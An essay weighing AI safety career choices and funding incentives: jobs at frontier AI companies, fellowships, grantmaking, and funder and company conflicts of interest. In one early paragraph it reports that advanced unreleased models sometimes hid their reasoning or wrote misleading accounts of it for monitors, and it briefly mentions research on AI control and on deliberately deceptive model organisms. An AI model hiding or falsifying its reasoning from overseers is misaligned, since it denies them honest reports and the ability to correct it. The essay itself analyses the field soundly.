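People who argue for taking a safety job at a frontier AI company usually make three claims: some important work can only be done with the company's own models, insiders can influence its decisions, and the skills transfer to later jobs. 80,000 Hours recommends considering roles in technical safety, governance, the design of company safety policies, and information security, such as protecting models from theft.

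The need for access has become easier to defend. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Madison Mills (2026) that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Outsiders can't study this behaviour without access to the models.

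But plenty of safety work, such as theoretical research, doesn't need this access. Redwood Research did the early work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems from outside the companies. So the engineer should ask what she could do at the company that she couldn't do at the university with a public model.

Critics object that safety work inside a company mostly helps it scale up faster, either because the results improve the next product or because they give executives an excuse to continue. Whether this is true of a particular team depends on how the company responds when safety work finds a problem. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. These are the companies' own accounts, but a candidate should ask for similar evidence that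 a safety finding slowed the company down or cost it money.

If all safety researchers stayed away from AI companies, the companies might also ignore good research done elsewhere. A published method doesn't help until someone at a company reads it, adapts it to the company's models and persuades colleagues to use it. One critic replied that ordinary engineers could follow a reliable public manual for alignment, but no such manual exists.

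The evidence that insiders can influence decisions is mixed. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, employees threatened to leave and he returned. So staff can have great power when most of them want the same thing, but in this case they used it against a board that had accused Altman of dishonesty. In 2024, several senior safety researchers left OpenAI, citing a lack of support, and the company then dissolved their team. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly never provided it. A new recruit is unlikely to get more from the company than senior researchers could with a public promise.

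Someone who helps draft a safety policy at one AI company might also influence others. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safety measures to its models' capabilities led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. Critics doubt that junior staff can achieve much, even by whistleblowing, because companies may share the most alarming information only with senior people, and someone who has spoken out once will probably lose access to sensitive work.

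Employees may also come to share their employer's views without hearing a good argument for them. Staff at AI companies do tend to be more optimistic about alignment, but this may be because optimists are more likely to apply, because colleagues exert social pressure, or because insiders know something reassuring. Mills's report is evidence that not everyone conforms, since many of the employees she describes no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely, and some people want to stop training new ones. But her sources are not a random sample. Several employees also thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, so employees who keep their own judgement may still have little influence.

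Pay makes it harder to leave or speak up. If the engineer owns $3 million of company stock and a public warning from her would cut the share price by 5%, speaking up would cost her $150,000. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep enough savings to quit, keep friends outside the company, and watch for changes that turn a safety job into something else. Before she starts, the engineer could also write down what would make her resign and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

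The third premise, that the skills transfer, is probably true for most people. 80,000 Hours considers frontier AI companies among the best places to gain experience of AI. But anyone who can get a research job at one may already be good enough to do useful work elsewhere, and government institutes, non-profits and universities now offer good training too. Some later employers, such as a government or an independent testing group, might also distrust a former employee who still holds company stock. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it.

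The company also benefits, because others may conclude that it is trustworthy when a respected safety researcher joins. A candidate can reduce this effect by saying publicly what she does and doesn't endorse, but most people who notice the appointment will never read her statement.

### Capabilities jobs as training

The dispute is sharper over jobs that directly advance AI capabilities, which some people take to learn skills for later safety work. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects answers on this question from 11 of the 22 experts the organisation approached before writing its 2023 review. It chose people with a range of views, so the answers are more useful for their arguments than as a poll.

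One expert thought that junior people interested in technical jobs at AI companies should probably take them, because the benefit of what they learned would outweigh the harm of their small contribution to capabilities. The same expert was more critical of senior fundraising and publicity jobs, which help a company a great deal and teach little that is useful for safety work. Another expert would support taking a capabilities job to build skills only if the person kept friends who worried about AI risk and kept reading about it. This expert favoured senior jobs and advised against junior ones for people hoping to change a company from within.

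Others rejected most capabilities work. One pointed out that some alignment problems may need many years of work however good the available models are. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without advanced AI and 10 years with it, but the world has only five years once advanced AI exists. Someone must then start before advanced AI arrives, and faster progress in capabilities leaves less time to do so. Another considered it unacceptable to publish any capabilities advance, and recommended jobs at companies that don't push the frontier or share their methods.

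One expert took a middle position, advising great caution about work that removes an obstacle to advanced AI, such as making large models more efficient to train, even if people would learn a lot from it. The expert thought that most academic machine learning doesn't remove such obstacles, and that students can usually choose whichever project will teach them most.

Another respondent argued that one extra person makes almost no difference. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would be an increase of 1/6,000. If progress sped up in proportion, three years of work would bring dangerous AI forward by about four hours. In the simple model of capability side effects, everyone else loses those four hours of safety work, worth about $500,000 at the rate Coefficient Giving plans to spend in 2026.

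The cost is higher if fewer people drive progress. Zvi Mowshowitz said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that only hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, advance the frontier in dangerous ways. If there are 1,000 such people, three years of work by an average one brings dangerous AI forward by about 26 hours, at a cost of $3 million. If the experience makes someone 20% more productive over ten later years of safety research, each worth $500,000, the gain is $1 million. That would justify the job on the first cost estimate but not the second. A beginner probably speeds up AI progress less than an average employee, and an exceptional engineer speeds it up more.

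Mowshowitz thinks that people who share his view of the risk should never take frontier capabilities jobs to build career capital, because they can gain experience with AI in places that don't push the frontier. He considers safety jobs at frontier AI companies acceptable if the candidate has checked that the work is real safety work and won't end up advancing capabilities.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about recommending jobs at leading AI companies. In 2023, its article *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that many roles had high potential to reduce risk, and listed the chance to shape a company's approach as a benefit. The 2024 rewrite, prompted partly by events at OpenAI, changed "many" to "some" and dropped that benefit from the summary. 80,000 Hours now describes influence over a company's culture as a bonus that shouldn't be a main reason to join. It advises against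 most jobs outside safety, including research on stronger models, marketing, fundraising and operations, unless the candidate greatly trusts the company's leaders.

Most of the current review is unchanged from 2024, so its comparison of companies is out of date. Its overall verdict is "it's complicated", which leaves the decision to the reader, but its advice about particular roles is fairly definite.

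### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in 2025, after nearly seven years, to help Anthropic write the document describing how its Claude models should behave. His public explanation covers all four parts of a job's value.

For direct work, he thought this document might affect many risks, including misuse by people seeking power. He took seriously the objection that most of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would do little. He replied that a model might also cause a disaster by following bad instructions, and that the line between obeying and disobeying can be blurred. He believed his background suited the work unusually well. He also expected to learn a lot about how companies develop AI, which he had written about for years from a distance, and thought this would be valuable even if he left.

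Carlsmith guessed that Anthropic does more good than harm, because it can publish safety research, set an example and share evidence of danger. A world without Anthropic seemed worse to him, though he acknowledged that this comparison has to include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He also thought a particular job could be worth taking even at a company that did harm overall.

Yet he thought there was at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. One reader thought the essay read like a full justification for refusing the job. But someone can want all the companies to stop and still think that, while they continue, one more careful person inside helps. Almost anyone who wants a well-paid job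 could use this reasoning, though, so it needs support from the details of the role.

Carlsmith negotiated some of those details in advance. He needs Anthropic's approval only for public writing about his work there, and can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He accepted that he was adding to a concentration of safety researchers at one company. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on LessWrong asked why he was comfortable taking stock when his own findings might show that further training was unsafe. In the essay, Carlsmith says he will arrange his finances so that he can afford for the stock to lose value, though he admits some risk of bias remains.

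He didn't explain how he compared the job with his alternatives, which he named as a large source of his uncertainty. Other people therefore can't use his decision as a general argument for joining. His case also rests on unusual qualifications. An engineer competing with many equally good candidates would add less by taking the job.

### Slow investments when time is short

Career capital is worth less if there is little time to use it. Suppose the engineer would do 1 unit of good a year in a job now. During a five-year doctorate she would do 0.3 units a year, and afterwards 2 units a year. The doctorate path's total catches up with the job's after 8.5 years. If her work stops mattering before then, because AI has caused a catastrophe or taken over the research, she should take the job.

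She doesn't know how long her work will matter, and a long future can outweigh a short one even if the short one is more likely. The table compares the two paths if her work matters for 4 years or for 20.

| Time available | Job now | Doctorate first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 units | 1.2 units |
| 20 years | 20 units | 31.5 units |

If the two futures are equally likely, the doctorate yields more work on average, about 16 units to the job's 12. The job is better only if the chance of the short future is above 80%. This assumes that a unit of work is equally valuable in both futures. If it does three times as much good in the short one, because fewer people will have had time to contribute, the threshold falls to about 58%.

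The answer changes again if early research is more valuable than later research. At the 20% yearly discount in the Center for AI Safety's model, the job is worth about 4.4 units and the doctorate about 3.7, even if she has the full 20 years.

A doctorate need not be a five-year commitment, however. A former fellow of MATS, which pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, said in a survey that they would pause a doctorate to join a safety team at Anthropic. If the engineer can leave after a year with little loss, she gives up much less by starting the doctorate than the table suggests. She could also choose a supervisor who lets her do safety research from the beginning. If she did 0.8 units a year as a student, the doctorate would catch up after six years.

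Short timelines also weaken plans to gain influence slowly inside a company. Someone who needs six years to reach a senior post will be too late if the important decisions come within three years.

### A grantmaker's job

Grantmaking is a good test of these criteria because a grantmaker does no research but can affect a lot of it. 80,000 Hours quotes a managing director at Coefficient Giving as saying that a new grantmaker can expect to direct $30 million in the first year, and that this figure could plausibly exceed $100 million.

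The grantmaker's own contribution is much smaller than $30 million, since the donor supplies the money and the grantees do the work. If nobody else would fill the post and the money would wait a year, the contribution is the value lost to the delay, which is $6 million at the same 20% yearly discount. If a runner-up would fill the post and choose grants that did 5% less good, the contribution is $1.5 million. Both figures are well above the $500,000 assumed for a year of research.

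The same leverage makes poor fit harmful. Someone who chooses grants 5% worse than those the runner-up would have chosen does $1.5 million of damage a year, and may never find out. Technical brilliance is weak evidence of fit for grantmaking. 80,000 Hours gives more weight to a record of judging people well, for example by hiring staff who went on to do excellent work. It discourages people who like to stay with one problem until they have solved it from taking the job.

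Grantmaking also builds some kinds of career capital better than others. Alex Lawsen, a grantmaker at Coefficient, said that a grantmaker can see the inner workings of ten organisations at once. But outsiders see little of a grantmaker's work, and the experience may not help much outside AI safety. That matters less to someone who expects to stay in the field or who thinks time is short. Ollie Rodriguez, who used to work at Longview Philanthropy, calls grantmaking more of a skill than a path, and many people will have to build that skill in another job first.

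An extra grantmaker lets a funder spend faster, which is good if the funder chooses well. At Coefficient, faster spending also increases the share of the field that depends on one organisation's judgement.

### What training programmes achieve

Fellowships try to give many people career capital at once, and most judge their success by where their graduates work. In 2024, MATS surveyed participants in its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or AI control, and another 29% did independent alignment research.

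The combined figure of 78% covers only the people who answered. The true share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did. It is probably in between, but people with good news may be more willing to fill in a survey. One respondent in the main sample worked on AI capabilities, and two more reported such work in late replies.

MATS also asked respondents what difference it had made. About 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, though "possibly" is a weak claim. Only 8% thought MATS had made their publication much better. But one respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS, and averages can miss rare successes like this.

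A later survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS acknowledges that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper limit on its impact.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay used LinkedIn profiles to avoid relying on survey replies. He looked at 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that around 80% were working in AI safety. He judged this quickly by eye, without a formal definition. People who left the field may also be less likely to mention a fellowship on their profile. He estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

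None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done without the programme. Programmes choose people who are already able and interested, and many of them would have entered the field anyway. When MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done instead, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% alignment research with a mentor, and 21% non-alignment work at a technology company.

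Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, thinks the programme should be compared with junior researchers finding their own funding, moving to a city with many safety researchers and hoping a mentor answers their emails. On that view, the programme's main benefit is that people become good researchers sooner. That may be very valuable, but it is different from adding a researcher to the field, and counting graduates in safety jobs doesn't measure how much sooner they became good researchers.

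Programmes could get much better evidence of whether they work by following up with the applicants they reject. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group and only two gave a response rate for their surveys. Yet these programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, which made around 120 offers.

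A programme could compare the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected, since the two groups should be similar. Suppose that, two years later, 70% of 60 narrowly accepted applicants work in AI safety, compared with 55% of 60 narrowly rejected ones. The programme would seem to have raised the share by 15 percentage points, far less than counting graduates alone would suggest. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. Combining four years of applicants would cut the margin to about 9 points.

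The comparison would measure the effect only on borderline applicants, and the strongest ones might gain more or less. At MATS, mentors rank candidates separately, so the cutoff varies between mentors. More than a fifth of the people in Clay's data had done at least two fellowships, so some rejected applicants will join a different programme. The result would then show how much one fellowship adds when others are available, which is close to what a funder needs to know.

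Graduates of a fellowship can be replaceable too. If a fellow takes a safety job that a runner-up would have done almost as well, the field gains less than a full researcher, even if the fellow would never have entered the field without the programme. A foundation considering whether to fund a fellowship could ask which employers had struggled to fill the jobs its graduates took, and make the grant conditional on following up with rejected applicants.

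## How money and reputation shape what organisations do

An organisation has an incentive problem when it gains by doing something other than what would most reduce risk. Suppose a funder will renew a fellowship's grant only if at least 80% of its graduates find jobs in AI safety. The fellowship can meet this target by admitting people who already have job offers, though it would do more good by training people who don't.

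A funder can end up paying for the wrong work even if every applicant is honest and nobody intends that result. If ten fellowships choose their fellows in ten different ways and the funder renews those that reach an 80% target, the ones that happened to admit the lowest-risk candidates will survive and grow.

### What gets an applicant funded

After his first round as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in 2021, Zvi Mowshowitz listed ten things that would get an applicant more money. He stressed that they were not the ten things he wanted applicants to do. Some were harmless, such as applying at all. But he also thought applicants would get more if they asked for a lot of money, fit a familiar category of work, and knew insiders without becoming so close to an evaluator that the evaluator had to recuse themselves.

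Most of this happened because evaluators had little time. They often relied on impressions they already had, and a trusted friend's recommendation saved them hours of checking an applicant. By Mowshowitz's count, most of the $9.6 million went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. The fund has no formal tie to the movement.

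The fund had more money than good projects it knew of, so once an applicant seemed better than nothing, the size of its grant depended largely on how much it could claim to use. Because the S-process tends to give more to projects that can use more, a group that needed $200,000 had a reason to claim it could use $400,000.

Spending attracts more money. Mowshowitz saw that a group that saved its grant risked its donors getting out of the habit of giving, while one that spent it could point to its larger size in the next application. This rewards groups for growing too fast to maintain quality, and gives them little reason to close when their work is done. The evaluators told a few groups not to feel obliged to spend their grants soon. A record of spending shows that a group can manage a large budget, but a funder also needs to know whether the work was any good. The funder could ask applicants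 what they would do with half the money, and promise not to count savings against them.

This evidence comes from one evaluator's account of one funding round. In 2026, Mowshowitz still considered the opening parts of that account highly relevant, although conditions had changed. He now saw far more good projects than the round could fund, so applicants had to compete and an inflated request should have worked less well. But the shortage of time had worsened, which probably made reputation matter more. He expects many newly rich donors to choose safe, legible projects too, or to give their money to cautious institutions that all make the same mistakes.

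Judging research by what is easy to measure also favours cheap kinds of research. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A funder who counted papers could get 300 computational papers for the price of one $300,000 study, but those papers would not show how people behave.

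Still, funders can't ignore legibility, because a project that nobody can explain is more often confused than brilliant. The demand for clear results can also tempt good groups to exaggerate. In the 2021 round, one organisation lost part of a large grant because it had based its impact claims on a faulty calculation and didn't correct them when someone pointed out the error. Mowshowitz mostly forgave it, partly because he thought grantmakers pressed groups hard for such figures.

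### Why researchers may choose easy problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks similar pressures have led most of his field to work on the wrong problems. His *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) opens with the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them in the park. He argues that most safety researchers work on problems they can make progress on, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them.

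Wentworth imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even if someone has tampered with the sensors that people would use to check its answers. After a few months, she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate between AI systems and produces some small results. He feels encouraged and his funders are pleased, so he continues. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on the central problem either, but only Bob has results to show.

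Funding only visible results can strongly push a field towards easy problems. Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and in a year 5% of the first group and 60% of the second get a visible result. If funders renew only those with results, about 2.5 people remain on the hard problem and 30 on the easy one, so 92% of those still funded work on the easy problem. This happens regardless of which problem matters more. Wentworth's argument therefore means that popularity is poor evidence of value, though he accepts that the easy problem could be the right one to work on.

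Wentworth also offers a psychological explanation. He says researchers glimpse the hard problem, see no way to start and turn back to something easier. They then justify the choice, for example by saying that their work will help with near-term systems and that those systems will solve the rest. This explanation is much harder to test, because Wentworth says that someone argued out of one justification will promptly find another. He can therefore treat any defence of ordinary alignment research as further evidence of avoidance.

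Wentworth's critics made several good points in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* and in later reviews. They argued that working on tractable problems is often sensible, and that a few people in any field make progress even though most work in it is poor. One commenter thought Wentworth was far too confident that Bob's research was a dead end, since people often give up on an approach at the first apparent obstacle. A reviewer also objected that he had misjudged the technical background of MATS fellows.

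Wentworth replied that the problem was the popularity of poor work rather than the amount of it, because newcomers copy whatever wins recognition. A commenter answered that capabilities research had the same problem and succeeded anyway. Many academics disliked the paper on the language model GPT-2, and few people noticed an early paper on how models improve with scale, though both turned out to be very important. These examples support Wentworth's view that recognition is a bad guide. The success of capabilities research is less reassuring about alignment, because capabilities researchers could eventually see which models worked better, while the real test of an alignment method may not come until it is too late to change the method.

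Wentworth is more positive about interpretability. He agreed in the discussion that the field might be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expects. The university group could cite this in its favour, but it would do little to reassure a funder who shares his timelines.

Wentworth blames recruitment through student effective altruism clubs. He wants people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, working in a community mostly separate from the current one. More knowledge might help someone like Alice start on a hard problem, but her funders would still be under pressure, because they can't easily tell good work from failure if good work can go years without results.

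Commenters cited Einstein on both sides of this question. He took about ten years to get from his first inkling of a theory to a result, but he also sent more than 14,500 letters in his lifetime. Someone with nothing to publish can usually still explain their reasoning to other experts. A funder could ask for working notes and pay two informed people to read them. It could also treat a clear explanation of why an approach failed as a research result, which would have let Alice keep her good reputation in the field without pretending to have succeeded.

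### What AI companies choose to study

Companies have their own reasons to prefer some kinds of safety research over others. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted the work of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server for papers published between January 2022 and July 2024, kept 80 on how to develop AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each in a single category.

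They also asked how much each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. The last column of the table shows how interested they expected companies to be in each kind.

| Area | What researchers try to do | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train AI on people's judgements, even on tasks people struggle to judge | 31 | Stays strong |
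| Interpretability | Explain a model from its internal parts | 19 | Stays strong |
| Robustness | Improve behaviour in unusual situations | 10 | Stays strong |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 | Stays strong |
| Power-seeking | Find and reduce a tendency to seek power | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Honesty | Make models report what they believe | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 | Grows somewhat |
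| Control | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design | Build systems with guarantees, such as formal proofs | 2 | Stays weak |
| Model organisms | Build small models with deliberate faults, such as deceptiveness, to study them | 1 | Stays weak |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | Stays weak |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. Commercial incentives convincingly explain the work on human feedback, which makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend customers. A company gains much less from research on model organisms. News that it has built a deceptive model could alarm the public and encourage regulation, and the company might be easier to sue if it had known about a danger in advance. Yet Anthropic's researchers pioneered this research, so commercial incentives don't fully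 determine what companies study.

The counts are an imperfect measure of research effort because companies keep some research private and one paper may be the work of two people or fifty. The search also missed relevant research, including a set of DeepMind tests of how AI systems cooperate, so the zero for multi-agent safety is too low. An earlier version of the study left out other papers because of errors in its code, and the published corrections restored them.

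Delaney and colleagues suggest that governments and donors may need to support the areas where company interest is forecast to stay weak. They warn that their study isn't enough to identify good grants, because they didn't assess which areas were promising. Safety by design, for example, might have attracted few papers because it doesn't work. The forecasts date from 2024, and a funder could easily check them by counting the papers again.

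*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a later, broader count by a different team. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and it includes problems that appear after release, such as bias and misinformation. The team used an AI model to help sort the papers. They found that company research had become more concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and that only academics still paid attention to bias.

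Strauss and colleagues argue that companies avoid research that might hurt sales. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical use or legal liability. But the share was only slightly higher, at 6%, for the universities, which don't sell chatbots. Lack of data may explain the shortage of research better than concern about sales does, since only the companies can see how customers use their models. If so, a grant for outside research on these problems will achieve little unless a company shares its data or the law requires it to.

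Companies' choices of research topic also influence what other researchers study. The team counted 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers on generative AI of all kinds, dividing the credit for joint papers. The company papers still had more citations in total, with an average of about 78 each compared with 22 for the university papers. Some of the difference must reflect quality and access to the best models, but a student looking for a topic that will earn recognition will still tend to follow the companies.

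### Depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the AI safety money that can be counted, which gives its opinions unusual weight. A policy group with a $2 million budget might get 70% of it from one funder. If its director thinks that publicly criticising the funder carries just a 5% chance of losing the grant, the expected loss is $70,000, and few directors would pay that much to publish an article. If the funder supplied 20% of the budget, the expected loss would be $20,000.

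Fear of losing a grant can lead directors to withhold criticism of a funder, even if the funder welcomes criticism and never punishes anyone for it. This is hard to detect because there is no record of criticism that nobody voiced. Jason Green-Lowe published his refusal letters after all the main funders had turned him down, when he had less to lose than a director who still hoped for a grant.

A mistaken refusal does more damage when one funder dominates a field than when there are many independent funders. The rejected group loses its largest potential source of money, and smaller donors may take the refusal as a sign that something is wrong with the group. It can then fail without anyone else having examined its work.

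Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has gone further and accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports the accusation and discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's own main funder. Coefficient does have ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, though according to the Associated Press he and Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

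These ties give Coefficient a conflict of interest, but they don't show that it caused the refusal. Coefficient may have thought that a campaign to pause AI would fail or backfire. A better test would be to compare grant decisions for similar groups that differ mainly in how much they oppose Anthropic.

In October 2025 Coefficient acknowledged that it held a concentrated share of the field's philanthropic money and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. New donors will do this only if they make their own decisions. Many don't, Oliver Habryka explains in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, because a rich person who wants help giving money away has to trust someone with much of their fortune, and so tends to choose someone they already know. If newly rich AI staff all know the same few advisers, the field may gain donors without gaining a wider range of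 opinions.

Relying on one donor is also a financial risk. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, groups lost grants they had been counting on from its Future Fund. The director of the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on animal welfare, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had since learned not to rely too heavily on one donor. Many AI safety groups may still have to do so.

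### Shared beliefs

People who learned the field from the same sources can also make correlated mistakes. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the field's institutions maintain its beliefs, looking at web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the far future and threats to human survival had merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

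Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. At each step the community gives her information, friends and a standard of success. A grantmaker who took the same route may find her funding proposal unusually clear because it uses familiar terms, while an equally good proposal from an economist needs more explanation.

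*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and highlights its account of close networks, shared jargon and reliance on reputation. These can produce a monoculture, in which everyone overlooks the same fault. However, every specialised field has jargon and friendships, and the study was not designed to test whether the community's beliefs are false. It also did not examine parallel groups in similar depth, such as researchers who focus on AI's present harms. The study gives funders a reason to seek outside opinions, but they cannot tell from it how much worse their decisions are without them.

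Moving the work into universities would help only partly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the field escaped some of academia's burdens by building its own institutions, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. But critics of the AI industry describe similar pressure in universities. The introduction to the journal issue that carried Ahmed's study, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, argues that a small group of industrialists limits what people can say in mainstream computer science publications.

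*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publish their materials and report attempts to find faults in their work, so that outsiders can challenge it. The proposal is useful because it doesn't require anyone to leave the community or change their beliefs. It works less well for grant decisions, where much of the evidence is private opinion about people.

### Money from AI companies

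The conflict is most direct when the money comes from a company whose products the research may harm. The clearest attempt to avoid this is OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, which came with a promise not to influence selection. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals, and the money let the project fund more of them.

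The timing makes the promise fairly credible for that round. OpenAI's share was also only roughly a fifth of the total, about £5.6 million of more than £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and public bodies from several countries among the other backers. But a company can influence research without choosing projects, because it can choose which funds to support, and a fund's managers may hope for another gift.

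OpenAI argues that companies should do research that needs the most advanced models, and that outsiders are well placed to explore theory and unusual ideas. This division of labour is sensible, and the UK institute had chosen its own topics. The arrangement also suits OpenAI, since a new theorem about debate is less likely to embarrass the company than an outside test of its latest model.

The OpenAI Foundation plans to support independent testing and industry standards, but it has a deeper conflict of interest because it has a claim on OpenAI's future profits. A test that led customers to abandon OpenAI's products would reduce the foundation's wealth. Until the foundation publishes its grants, outsiders can't check whether it supports testers who are willing to report such a result.

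Anthropic could soon become a much larger funder. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund holding 5% of Anthropic's shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and the board may add 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value. The fund might make large donations to non-profits, but Anthropic rules out using the shares for lobbying or political gifts. The company owns the fund outright. As of late October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

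Staff will choose where much of the rest goes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme that matches their gifts of stock. The company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff may have pledged $23 billion and that the company's match could add $53 billion. The seven founders have separately promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

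Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, since many of these donors also care about global poverty and animals. If they spent the $76 billion from staff and matching over ten years, and 13% went to AI safety, that would be about $1 billion a year, as much as Coefficient plans to give in 2026. The pledges may shrink if the share price falls, and employers can delay staff giving. OpenAI took about 18 months longer than expected to let employees donate their stock, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

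Suppose a non-profit that tests AI models gets $4 million of its $10 million budget from Anthropic staff. If a damning report on an Anthropic model led those donors to withhold half their gifts, the group would lose a fifth of its budget. A report that lowered the share price by 5% would also make future gifts of stock worth 5% less, even if every donor admired the report.

These donors can change the field just by preferring some approaches to others. Transformer expects them to favour groups that do evaluations, alignment research and moderate policy work, and to pass over groups that want to stop AI development. Each donor may sincerely hold these preferences, but people who think nobody should build advanced AI are less likely to work at Anthropic and own its stock.

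There is a good case for taking the money anyway, because much of this work would otherwise go unfunded and AI staff know which problems are urgent. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic about employees using their wealth to improve their own industry. But he doubts that groups paid to hold companies to account can resist commercial pressure unless the whole industry is accountable.

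How much independence matters depends on who has to trust the result. If company money doubles a group's output and readership, but a fifth of those readers don't believe the work because of the funding, the group still has 60% more readers who believe it. A mathematician can take such money with little loss of trust, because anyone can check a proof. A group that mainly evaluates Anthropic's models may lose nearly all its value if regulators stop believing its findings.

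### Safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest protection. It lets readers discount what they read, as with Transformer's note about Coefficient, but it doesn't remove the writer's need for next year's grant. It also helps more with small conflicts of interest than with large ones. A reader who learns that a tester gets 40% of its money from the company it tests knows there is a problem, but can't tell which findings, if any, the tester left out.

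Recusal keeps people from deciding on grants to friends or employers. In a small field, the person who knows a project best often has a tie to it, so the rule can exclude the best-informed judge. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round, Mowshowitz had to step aside from decisions about Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, and he thinks this cost Lightcone a fair amount of money. Recusal also doesn't correct for shared opinions, because an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic may still have learned everything they know about AI safety from people who have friends there.

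A pooled fund limits the power of any one donor. If OpenAI had withdrawn from the Alignment Project, almost four fifths of the money would have remained. Pooling helps less if most of the donors are AI companies with the same interests. Separate selection keeps donors out of decisions about individual grants. It works best when donors commit money several years in advance, because the people choosing grants then needn't worry about pleasing them. A single gift made after the experts have finished their reviews protects only that round of grants.

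Organisations differ in whether they accept money from AI companies and their staff. METR, the evaluation group, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has usually been stricter. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer asked in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety and two other non-profits had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' staff.

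A policy on conflicts of interest has to cover a company's staff as well as the company itself. Anthropic's safety framework calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has noted that its employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviews. A non-profit that owns no Anthropic stock could still depend on donations from people who do.

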